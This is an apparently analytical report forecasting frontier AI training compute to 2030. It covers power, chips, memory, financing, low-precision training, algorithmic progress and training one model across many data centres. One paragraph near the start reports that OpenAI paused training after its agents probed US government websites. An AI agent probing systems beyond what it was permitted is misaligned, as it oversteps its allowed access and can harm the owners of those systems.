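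Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training rewards the good ones, also lowers the FLOP count. Much of the work is generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Denain and Wu put utilisation at 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, so the right figure is uncertain. At 10%, all of Hyperion would deliver 3.2e27 FLOP in 100 days, less than half of the baseline. A shift towards reinforcement learning could therefore push measured training compute below the trend even if developers used as many chips as expected.

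GPT-5 is the best-known case of a developer choosing a smaller training run despite having more chips. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, although the company's fleet of chips was growing about fourfold a year. This was probably because reinforcement learning on a smaller model offered faster gains at that point than another increase in pretraining. OpenAI could still return to larger runs once it had scaled up the new method. Forecasters can therefore infer little about a company's next model from a doubling of its chips, but much more about what the company could do over several years.

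Developers also stopped some training for safety reasons in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models the company meant to deploy, and a hold on its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September, after its agents had probed US government sites. Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

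A two-week pause would have little effect on the forecast, because the baseline grows by less than 6% in that time. A six-month pause would put a developer behind by a factor of two. The developer would later recover some of this, since construction continues during a pause and the delayed run could start on more chips.

### Electricity

The 99 data centres in Epoch AI's database can supply 15.7 gigawatts to their computing hardware. With cooling and other overheads this comes to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Actual consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

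The 2024 report projected that the largest single campus would have between 1 and 5 gigawatts in 2030, and the industry has already reached the bottom of this range. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as the largest planned, at 2.3 gigawatts, and it should be complete in the second quarter of 2028. New Carlisle should reach 1.9 gigawatts the same year. But Fairwater will have only about 1.8 times the power that Colossus 2 has now, while a doubling every ten months would give 3.5 times by the time it is complete. Developers can turn empty land into a working data centre in under two years, so they could still build a larger site by late 2028.

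Power becomes a much harder limit at the end of the decade. If training runs don't get longer, a run that keeps up with the trend would need about 17 gigawatts in 2030, while the five largest planned sites together will have 9.1. One campus is very unlikely to be enough, so the baseline forecast already assumes that developers will pool power across several regions.

Grid connections limit how quickly this power arrives. A utility has to study a large new connection and often build lines and substations for it, so a site that has finished this process is worth far more than undeveloped land. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the cloud company Fluidstack avoided some of the wait by taking five sites from developers that already had power and permits. The sites have between 168 and 430 megawatts each and 1.43 gigawatts in total. This is quicker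 than waiting for one large connection, but it splits the capacity across sites. Although the split hardly matters for serving customers, none of the five sites could hold a record training run, so Anthropic becomes more dependent on multi-site training.

### Chips and memory

A modern AI chip consists of processors cut from advanced silicon wafers, stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed them data, and packaging that connects the two. Factories have to expand production of all three at once, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows the shortage moving from one to another. Packaging was in shortest supply in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could produce. After TSMC expanded, memory became the bottleneck, and the same four companies bought almost the whole supply in the second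 half of 2025. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

AI companies can't easily get more high-bandwidth memory because they already buy nearly all of it. Epoch AI found that the four designers took over 90% of the world's packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced wafers. They can get more wafers by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, but there are almost no other buyers of this memory to outbid. Chip production can therefore grow only as fast as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron add capacity, or as fast as designers learn to use less memory per chip. Memory per chip is currently rising. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its H200.

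Epoch AI finds that new computing capacity has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Growth in the total stock also seems to have slowed. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put it at 3.3x a year since 2022, while Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives 2.6x for the latest year. Google's chips are an exception. Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled its quarterly shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

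The leading developers' current share of the world's AI chips limits how long they can grow faster than the total supply. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of working capacity at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start at 20% and their capacity grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x, so they use about 80% of the total within five years. If the world's capacity grows only 2.5x a year, they would reach 100% in about three and a half years, by the middle of 2029. Their growth would have to slow well before that, because Google, Meta and others also want chips.

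### Money

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle pay for much of the construction. Their capital spending has grown about 70% a year since the release of GPT-4, while their operating cash flow has grown 23%. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that, on these trends, capital spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter. Advisor Perspectives (2026), a site for financial advisers, dates the crossover to the second quarter. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

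All five companies are still profitable. On current trends, Oracle has already passed the point where spending exceeds cash, but Microsoft wouldn't reach it until the third quarter of 2028. For the group as a whole, further growth in spending now has to be funded from cash reserves, which are large at every company except Oracle, or by outside investors. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon and Nvidia have sold bonds, according to The Decoder.

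So far investors have been willing to provide the money. Anthropic announced a $50 billion construction programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI has identified nearly $50 billion of debt raised for its computing infrastructure. Separate companies borrow the money, buy the chips or construct the buildings, and repay their lenders from the rent. If the rent stops, Anthropic's suppliers cover part of the loss. Broadcom provides this protection for $30 billion of the $34.5 billion borrowed for chips. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% for the $4.5 billion without protection.

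The two sets of loans are good evidence that lenders will finance the next few gigawatts, but weaker evidence about the end of the decade. They work out at about $45 billion per gigawatt. Broadcom and its financial partners hope to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028, which would mean around $900 billion of debt at that price. The guarantees also concentrate the risk, because Broadcom and Google profit from selling the chips whose loans they support. A fall in demand would reduce their sales and trigger their guarantees at the same time.

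### Whether growth will slow

The argument for a slowdown is that training runs can't outgrow the chip supply indefinitely, memory will be short until at least the end of 2027, and the largest builders' combined capital spending now exceeds their operating cash flow. Total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, growing training compute 4x a year would require spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. It thinks that is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

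Companies' current behaviour is evidence against an early slowdown. Capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 was $156.1 billion, close to the $155.1 billion that Epoch AI had projected in February. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the trend at $770 billion for the year and over $1 trillion in 2027. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing 4x a year, while OpenAI's is growing 3x. These companies could also move some of their existing compute from experiments to final training runs. A developer that uses a tenth of its research compute for final runs could double the largest one without buying anything, though it would have to give up some experiments.

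Both arguments can be right because they apply to different years. Until about 2028, the sites under construction are large enough for a training run that keeps up with the trend, and developers can still increase their share. After that, the forecast depends on spending that nobody has committed to yet.

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If sales grow 2.5x in 2026, they will sell about 34 million more that year. If spending then rises by 30% in 2027, to about $1 trillion, and stays flat after that, while chips continue to offer 30% more computing power per dollar each year, a rough calculation puts the total sold at about 340 million by the middle of 2030. With the cautious settings used above, the baseline run of 2e29 FLOP needs 78 million of these, or 23%, which is just below the quarter that the 2024 report's central case allows for one run.

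If additions kept growing 2.5x a year instead, the same run would need only about 6% of the world's chips. But that growth would require annual spending to pass $5 trillion by 2029.

The baseline could still hold if investment levelled off after 2027, provided that one developer controlled an extraordinary share of the world's computing power. A 5x trend could not hold under flat spending, because it leads to 6e29 FLOP in 2030, which would take more than two thirds of all the AI chips ever sold.

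## Gains from better chips, lower precision and more efficient algorithms

The power and chips a training run needs depend on how much work each chip does, and the baseline already assumes large improvements. Epoch AI's estimate that the 2e29 FLOP run would need 6 gigawatts relies on a 24-fold saving in power since Llama 3.1 405B, so 5,000 times the compute would take only about 200 times the power.

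Llama's cluster needed 27 megawatts, or about 1,700 watts for each H100, of which the chip itself draws 700 and its share of the cooling, networking and other equipment uses the rest. Epoch AI then projected six years ahead. The work that training chips do per watt had grown 1.28x a year since 2010, which gives a little over 4x. Moving to 8-bit arithmetic gives another 2x, and longer runs give 3x, since training times had grown 20% a year. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so 5,000 times as much compute would need 208 times Llama's power. That is 5.6 gigawatts, which Epoch AI rounded to 6.

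A longer training run spreads the same work over more days, so fewer chips have to run at once, but it doesn't save any energy. Tripling the length of Llama's run would take it to about seven months. Recent frontier runs have been much shorter than that, so developers have not yet reduced the number of chips they need in this way.

### How fast chips are improving

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) has the best data on chips in use. It covers 500 systems and fits trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened between 2019 and early 2025. The 16-bit speed of these leading systems grew 2.5x a year, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6x a year. Across AI chips in general, 16-bit speed grew only 1.38x a year, probably because the leading systems use the best chips available.

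When power is the limit, the right measure is work per watt rather than speed per chip, because faster chips also draw more power. Work per watt in the leading systems grew 1.34x a year, which compounds to 5.8x over six years. Chip speed grew 1.6x a year, which compounds to 17x, so a forecast based on chip speed would underestimate the power needed by a factor of about three.

Even 5.8x may be too high. Pilz and colleagues also projected that the leading system of June 2030 would do 2e22 FLOP per second and need 9 gigawatts. That is 3.8 times as much computation per watt as Llama's cluster, close to Epoch AI's original 4x. The 5.8x and 3.8x figures differ because the researchers fitted speed, power and efficiency separately, so the table uses a range.

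| Saving since Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 assumption | Current trends, 8-bit | Current trends, ideal 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per watt | 4x | 4x to 5.8x | 4x to 5.8x |
| Lower precision | 2x | 2x | 4x |
| Longer runs | 3x | 1x | 1x |
| Combined | 24x | 8x to 12x | 16x to 23x |
| Power for 2e29 FLOP | 6 GW | 12 to 17 GW | 6 to 9 GW |

Without longer training runs, the baseline would need about twice the power that Epoch AI first calculated, even with the faster efficiency trend. Training in 4-bit arithmetic could make up most of the difference, but only if it worked as well in practice as in theory.

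Nvidia's Blackwell chips were its first to support 4-bit arithmetic directly. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by Nvidia, the GB200 version multiplies 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones, and the later GB300 six times as fast. Both handle 8-bit numbers at twice the 16-bit speed. Comparing a GB300's 4-bit speed with an H100's 16-bit speed therefore combines the gain from a better chip with a sixfold gain from lower precision. The same caution applies to Nvidia's Rubin chips and to Google's AI chips, called TPUs. At equal precision, a chip released four years after the H100 must do about 2.7 times as much work per watt to keep up with the trend of 1.28x a year.

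Price also matters because money may limit training runs before power does. The cost of the leading systems grew 1.9x a year while their speed grew 2.5x, so the computing power a dollar buys grew about 1.3x a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a faster rate of 1.5x a year over six decades. After four years, a dollar would buy about 2.9 times as much computing power at the first rate and about five times as much at the second.

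### Training with fewer bits

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a mantissa that holds its digits. When each number uses fewer bits, a chip can move and multiply more numbers per second but must round them more coarsely. A 16-bit format has 65,536 possible bit patterns. Nvidia's 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

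To fit a model's numbers into this range, the chip rescales them in blocks of 16. If the largest number in a block is 0.12, the chip divides the whole block by 0.02, so that 0.12 becomes 6, the top of the range. Another number in the block, 0.045, becomes 2.25, which rounds to 2 and is later converted back to 0.04. But if the block also contains 1.2, the chip has to divide by 0.2 instead, and 0.045 becomes 0.225, which rounds to 0. Because one unusually large number can cause others in its block to round to 0, smaller blocks lose less information. An older 4-bit format, MXFP4, uses blocks of 32.

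The chip uses 4-bit numbers only as inputs to the large matrix multiplications and adds up the products at higher precision. It also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the model's parameters, because each training step changes them so slightly that a 4-bit copy would round most of the changes away.

Even so, training failed when Nvidia used 4-bit inputs in every linear layer, the layers that do most of this multiplication. The last few layers need a wider range and finer steps than four bits allow, so Nvidia kept 16% of the linear layers in a 16-bit format. It also mixed the numbers within blocks to spread out extreme values, and used the same rounded parameters in the forward and backward passes.

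Rounding causes another problem in gradients, the corrections that training calculates. If the chip always rounds 2.25 down to 2, the errors keep pushing the model in the same direction. Nvidia's method rounds at random instead, so 2.25 becomes 2 three quarters of the time and 3 otherwise, which makes the average correct. When Nvidia removed any one of these measures from a model with 12 billion parameters, the loss got worse.

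### What 4-bit training costs and gains

Nvidia trained that model on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for the first 80% of training and slightly more than 1.5% higher by the end. The two models scored almost the same (62.58% and 62.62%) on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, but the 4-bit model scored about three points lower on coding.

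Under the Chinchilla formula, a 1.5% loss penalty would cancel the entire gain from ten times the compute. With the replication's coefficients, ten times Llama's compute lowers the loss from 1.892 to 1.867 nats, and adding 1.5% raises it to 1.895. It's unclear whether a much larger model would suffer the same percentage penalty, and the similar exam scores suggest that the loss overstates the damage.

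Another Nvidia experiment suggests a smaller penalty. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 1 trillion tokens, its loss was about 1.5% higher with Nvidia's format than with 16-bit training, and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match Nvidia's format. If closing each percentage point of the gap takes 36% more tokens, closing the remaining 1.5 points would take nearly 60% more, and probably more than that because returns diminish. This would still offset much of the twofold speed advantage of 4-bit over 8-bit arithmetic on a GB200.

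Nvidia found that developers can avoid part of the penalty by switching to 16-bit arithmetic for the final stage of training. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters trained using 4-bit arithmetic for about 4.5 trillion of 6 trillion tokens and 16-bit for the rest. But the 4-bit stage was only about 20% faster than 16-bit training would have been. If 4-bit multiplication is four to six times as fast, a 20% gain would correspond to speeding up only about a fifth of the work. Other operations still ran at higher precision, and rescaling the numbers takes time too. Large models would probably gain more because they spend more of their time on matrix multiplication.

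The baseline assumes that training precision stops at 8 bits, so successful 4-bit training would be a gain beyond it. Current evidence supports a much smaller gain than the 2x to 3x over 8-bit that Blackwell's peak speeds suggest. FLOP counts would also exaggerate the benefit, because a 4-bit operation counts as one FLOP even if rounding makes it less useful for training.

### From physical to effective compute

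Better chips make each operation cheaper, while better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. If a new method reaches the same loss with 1/f of the compute, researchers call f its compute-equivalent gain, and:

effective compute = f × training compute

If f triples each year, it reaches 81 after four years. A run of 2e29 FLOP would then perform as well as a run of 1.6e31 FLOP using the methods available at the start. The baseline does not include any of this gain.

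Developers don't publish matching frontier runs that use old and new methods, so researchers estimate f indirectly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to the losses that language models from 2012 to 2023 achieved on two standard text datasets. It found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every eight to nine months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes the central estimate as 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This works out at 2.7x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x, and forecasters usually round the central figure to 3x.

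The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives much the same range, 2x to 6x. But a later calculation with updated data widened the interval to 1.5x–64x, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The estimates may also be biased, because developers with more compute tend to have better methods, and the two effects are hard to separate statistically. One proposed correction would cut the total gain since 2012 by about a factor of ten, lowering the annual rate to roughly 2x.

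### Measuring algorithms with benchmarks

Loss on old collections of text misses many of the abilities that developers now care about. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and then related a model's capability to its training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

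Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes within the same Llama family gives an estimate of k, because Meta trained the models in each family with the same methods. The average k over three families was 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

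The estimate's weakness is k, which is estimated from only four models per family. A small change in k has a large effect because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and an estimate of 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20x. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1x to 50x a year when statistical uncertainty is included, so their data are compatible with almost no algorithmic progress.

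*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports much faster progress but measures something different, namely how quickly later developers could match an existing capability with less compute. For each of several scores on a benchmark index, MIRI fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for the lowest training compute. The median of these lines gives 16x a year. A weighted average, with weights that the author chose, gives about 60x.

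The individual lines range from 2x to 30,000x a year, and some use only two or three models. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suggested that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for their abilities, had inflated the result. The author removed both and still got 16x for the median and 44x for the average, and the critic withdrew the objection. Other objections are harder to answer. Developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models do more computation when they answer, which training compute doesn't include.

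Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier, because developers can use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute, but this required training the larger model first. The largest training run of 2030 will have no larger model to imitate, so MIRI's rate is a better guide to how quickly competitors could copy the resulting model than to how capable it will be.

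### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates treat f as a number that grows with time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models with and without particular improvements. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7x gain over an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, but combining the improvements gave 7.9x.

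The main exception was the change from LSTMs to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9x at an easy loss target to 29x at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, and got 352x. The Chinchilla law's better split between parameters and tokens contributed another 3.7x, and everything else 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88% of the total came from Transformers and the Chinchilla split, whose benefits depend on scale.

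*From AGI to ASI* multiplies annual gains of 1.5x from cheaper hardware, 2.5x from investment and 3x from algorithms, and rounds the result down to 10x annual growth in effective compute. If much of the 3x appears only because training runs keep getting larger, the factors aren't independent, and slower growth in compute would also reduce algorithmic gains.

The measured efficiency gain depends just as much on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency advantage grows 63% a year over LSTMs but stays at 2x over dense Transformers. A historical rate measured against an obsolete design may therefore be a poor guide to future gains over today's models.

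There is still little evidence for scale dependence. The LSTM runs used less than 1e17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude. Scale also can't easily explain why capabilities kept improving over a year in which, according to Epoch AI, training compute grew little. Better data may explain more of that improvement. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compared the model designs and datasets of 2019 with recent ones in small experiments, and the improvement in data made more difference than the improvement in model design. But the article calls it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less.

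### How far the estimates diverge

The table compounds each rate over four years, roughly the time left until the baseline run. The Epoch AI figure is one author's judgement, with an 80% interval, and includes gains from post-training.

| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year | Gain after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1x | 19x |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss on text, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 53x |
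| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores | 6x (1x to 50x) | 1,300x (1x to 6 million) |
| Epoch AI | Judgement from several studies | 10x (2x to 50x) | 10,000x (16x to 6 million) |
| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16x | 66,000x |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60x | 13 million |

Even the difference between algorithmic efficiency gains of 3x and 6x a year compounds to a factor of 16 after four years. That is about as much as training compute grows in two years on the 4.1x trend, and more than the current savings from chips and 8-bit arithmetic combined. Uncertainty about algorithms therefore matters more for effective compute than most hardware questions.

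Several other estimates are also near 3x, but they are weaker support than they seem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes an estimate of 3.2x a year, based on falling prices for a fixed score on science questions, which measures the cost of running models rather than training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that such gains come mostly from distillation, and that their apparent agreement with training estimates is misleading.

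The rates measured on loss, 2.1x to 2.7x a year, are the right ones for the Chinchilla formula. The faster rates include improvements that raise test scores without making the model better at predicting text, so using them would make the formula predict a lower loss than the model would reach.

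## Training one model in step across several data centres

Unless training runs get much longer, the baseline run of 2e29 FLOP will need about 12 to 17 gigawatts in 2030, several times the power of the largest planned campus. That run therefore depends on training one model in many data centres at once, nearly as fast as if they were a single site.

### How the sites stay in step

The usual method is synchronous data parallelism. Every site starts with an identical copy of the full model. For each update, the developer divides a batch of training data among the sites in proportion to their computing power. Each site runs its share through its copy and calculates a gradient, a list with one correction for every parameter. The sites then exchange and average their gradients, and each applies the average to its copy, so the copies are identical again before the next batch starts.

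Suppose three equally large sites calculate corrections of 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 for one parameter. All three apply the average, 0.2. A single data centre processing the whole batch would have calculated the same correction, apart from rounding. Spreading the work over several sites therefore affects how fast the model trains but not its final quality.

This method suits long distances because the sites communicate only once per update. Other ways of dividing the work need much more communication. In tensor parallelism, for example, several chips split each matrix multiplication, and according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, they must combine their results after every one or two multiplications. So developers keep that traffic inside a site.

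To average the gradients, the sites can form a ring and cut the gradient into as many pieces as there are sites. Each piece travels around the ring and picks up every site's contribution, and the total then travels on until every site has it. If pieces move in both directions at once, the exchange takes roughly:

exchange time ≈ signal delay around the ring + (parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ bandwidth

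Whether this is short enough depends on the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer updates, and so fewer exchanges with more time between them. But beyond the critical batch size, larger batches bring little benefit. A gradient calculated from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the best correction, and more tokens make it more accurate, until it is so accurate that further tokens hardly change it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, describe this with a formula from earlier research:

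progress per update = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, an update makes half of the maximum progress. A batch ten times larger makes 91% of it, so ten times the computation produces only 1.8 times the progress per update.

### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a design for a very large run of this kind. The design places data centres next to 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects them with a 4,800 km ring of optical fibre. The plants represent places where the grid has spare capacity, and Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants would be available.

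The sites hold about 51,000 racks, each with 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Together, the chips are equivalent to about 9 million H100s, or six times what Colossus 2 has now. With 8-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, the sites deliver about 5e28 FLOP in 100 days, 100 times the training compute of Grok 4.

The imagined model is a mixture of experts with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for any one token. It trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, so the formula from the start of this report gives 6 × 4e12 × 2e15 = 4.8e28 FLOP. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run needs about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds for 100 days.

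Epoch AI allowed the exchange to take 5% of that time, or about a quarter of a second. Light takes 5 microseconds to travel through a kilometre of fibre, so the delay around the ring is 24 milliseconds. The gradients have 16 bits per parameter and come to 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million billion bits), which take about 0.19 seconds to send at 6 petabits per second. The total of about 0.21 seconds is within the allowed time, so the run would take at most five days longer than on a single site.

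A link of 6 petabits per second, with 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA, would cost about $410 million. Laying the fibre would cost about $290 million, mostly for digging, and the switches another $120 million. The total is less than 1% of the $90 billion that the buildings would cost, and the racks inside them would cost a further $150 billion.

### Which assumptions carry the result

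The batch size matters most. Epoch AI extrapolated it from a 2025 study by Bergsma and colleagues, who found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens. Another formula, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, gives a batch size of only about 280 million tokens for the same run. The table shows the effect of smaller batches if the rest of the design stayed the same and computation paused during each exchange.

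| Tokens per batch | Where the figure comes from | Time per batch | Time added to a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | Bergsma and colleagues, extrapolated | 4.8 s | 4 days |
| 280 million | Zhang and colleagues, extrapolated | 1.2 s | 17 days |
| 63 million | Largest batch for DeepSeek V3 | 0.27 s | 77 days |
| 4 million | GPT-3 | 0.017 s | Over 3 years |

So the design works well with either formula but poorly with the batches that DeepSeek used. That may be too harsh a test, because DeepSeek V3 trained on only 14.8 trillion tokens. For a run of that size, the two formulas give batches of 95 million and 28 million tokens, and DeepSeek's 63 million lies between them. This is mildly encouraging, although the 10-gigawatt run would train on more than 100 times as many tokens.

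If batches had to stay at 63 million tokens, the developer could buy more bandwidth. Tripling it would cost about $300 million more at Epoch AI's prices and cut the delay from 77 days to 31. But no amount of bandwidth could cut the delay below 9 days, because signals would still take 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. To reduce it further, the developer would have to overlap the exchange with other work, for example by sending the gradients of the last layers while the chips are still calculating those of the earlier ones.

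The ratio of training tokens to parameters matters less. The design assumes 500 tokens per active parameter, far more than the compute-optimal 20, because developers like smaller models that are cheap to run. At 20 tokens per active parameter and the same sparsity, the model would have 360 trillion parameters and each exchange would take almost a second. But the run would also need fewer updates, even though training on fewer tokens implies a smaller critical batch size. Exchanges would then add about 9 days to the run, instead of 4.

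Distance matters even less. A ring 11,000 km long, the 2024 report's high-end figure for a loop connecting the major American data centres, would lengthen the run by less than a day. Reliability over such distances is a more serious concern. Epoch AI assumes the fibre corrupts less than one bit in 1e15, so an exchange needs about one retransmission, which takes a millisecond. *GeoPipe* (2025), a proposal for training across several data centres, describes more packet loss and slower stragglers on links of tens to hundreds of kilometres, and suggests a dedicated optical network to avoid them. Epoch AI's design also relies on dedicated fibre. A single exchange of its gradients would take about 32 hours over a 10-gigabit internet connection.

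The design also needs four times as many tokens as Epoch AI estimates there are in all the text on the indexed web. Epoch AI chose pure pretraining as a worst case. It expects a real run to use much of its compute for generating synthetic data and for reinforcement learning, which are both easier to spread across sites.

### What developers have done so far

The best public test at long distance comes from Nvidia, which in 2025 trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. Each site had 1,536 chips, and a signal between them took 21 milliseconds round trip. Together, the two sites reached over 96% of the speed of a single site with the same number of chips, and utilisation fell only from 51% to 49%.

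Two techniques kept the loss small. Each data centre first combined the gradients of its own chips, so only the combined result had to cross the long link. The software also split this traffic into chunks and sent them while the chips were calculating. The figures come from the vendor that sells the product, but the result agrees with the simple calculation above. The test was much smaller than the 10-gigawatt design, which has about 1,200 times as many chips, 23 sites instead of two, and gradients more than 200 times as large.

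Google trained Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, across multiple data centres, but Epoch AI could not establish how far apart they were. Epoch AI estimates that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four neighbouring buildings with a total of 20 to 200 megawatts. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. These runs show that frontier developers can split a commercial training run, but not that they can do so across several regions.

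Meta has tested the method with far more chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps each copy of the model within one building or part of a building and exchanges gradients between nearby buildings. Communication between buildings had 30 times the latency of communication within a rack, but hardware failure was the larger problem. With 100,000 chips, something fails every 18 minutes. If every chip has to stop and restart together, each restart takes 10 minutes, so the cluster trains only 44% of the time.

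Meta's solution restarts only the copy that contains the fault, while the others continue. The restarted copy downloads the current parameters and contributes a gradient of zero to the next exchange, after which it matches the others again. In a test with 98,000 chips, this cut the interruption to 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80%. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant effect on the model's quality, but they tested for this with only 256 chips.

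The 10-gigawatt design has about 37 times as many chips, so at Meta's failure rate something would break every 30 seconds, or once every six updates. Even a single site would have a failure about every 11 minutes. Each site would need many separate copies of the model so that one fault doesn't stop the whole site. One of the more generous assumptions in Epoch AI's calculation is that developers have already solved coordination within a site.

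Microsoft has announced the most ambitious network, which it plans to use to connect large AI data centres, including its Fairwater sites, so that customers can train one model across several regions. In 2025 Microsoft's Scott Guthrie put the network's capacity at up to 400 terabits, a fifteenth of one link in Epoch AI's design. At 400 terabits per second, exchanging the gradients of the 72-trillion-parameter model would take nearly 3 seconds. For a model of 2 trillion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, it would take less than a tenth of a second. The network could therefore be fast enough for current models, but the announcement is evidence of Microsoft's plans, not of a completed training run.

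*Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) describes training across data centres as increasingly common and gives two examples, Gemini and INTELLECT-1. INTELLECT-1 has only 10 billion parameters, and its developers trained it across three continents by synchronising less often. The paper proposes having devices inside the network add up the gradients, which would reduce the traffic each site handles.

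### How much this adds to the forecast

Multi-site training could increase the power available to one run up to about tenfold. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that several sites could supply 2 to 45 gigawatts, compared with 1 to 5 gigawatts for one campus. Its central estimate for several sites was 8 gigawatts, about a quarter of the 30 gigawatts it expected American data centres to have for AI by 2030.

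Training across several data centres increases the possible training compute by a factor of two at the bottom of Epoch AI's ranges and about seven at the top. But the 2024 report's median chip supply allows only 9e29 FLOP, so a developer with 45 gigawatts would probably run out of chips before power. Even the 10-gigawatt design would need nearly half of all the AI computing power that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

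The baseline already includes this gain, so the forecast would fall if multi-site training didn't work. Epoch AI calculated that a single 5-gigawatt campus would need to train for more than 300 days to reach 2e29 FLOP in 2030. In the two or three months typical of recent runs, it would reach less than a third of that compute.

The 10-gigawatt design would provide 5e28 FLOP, a quarter of the baseline's 2e29. It uses chips available in 2025, with which the baseline run would need about 40 gigawatts. If work per watt improves by 1.28x a year for five more years, the requirement falls to about 12 gigawatts, at the low end of the earlier estimate.

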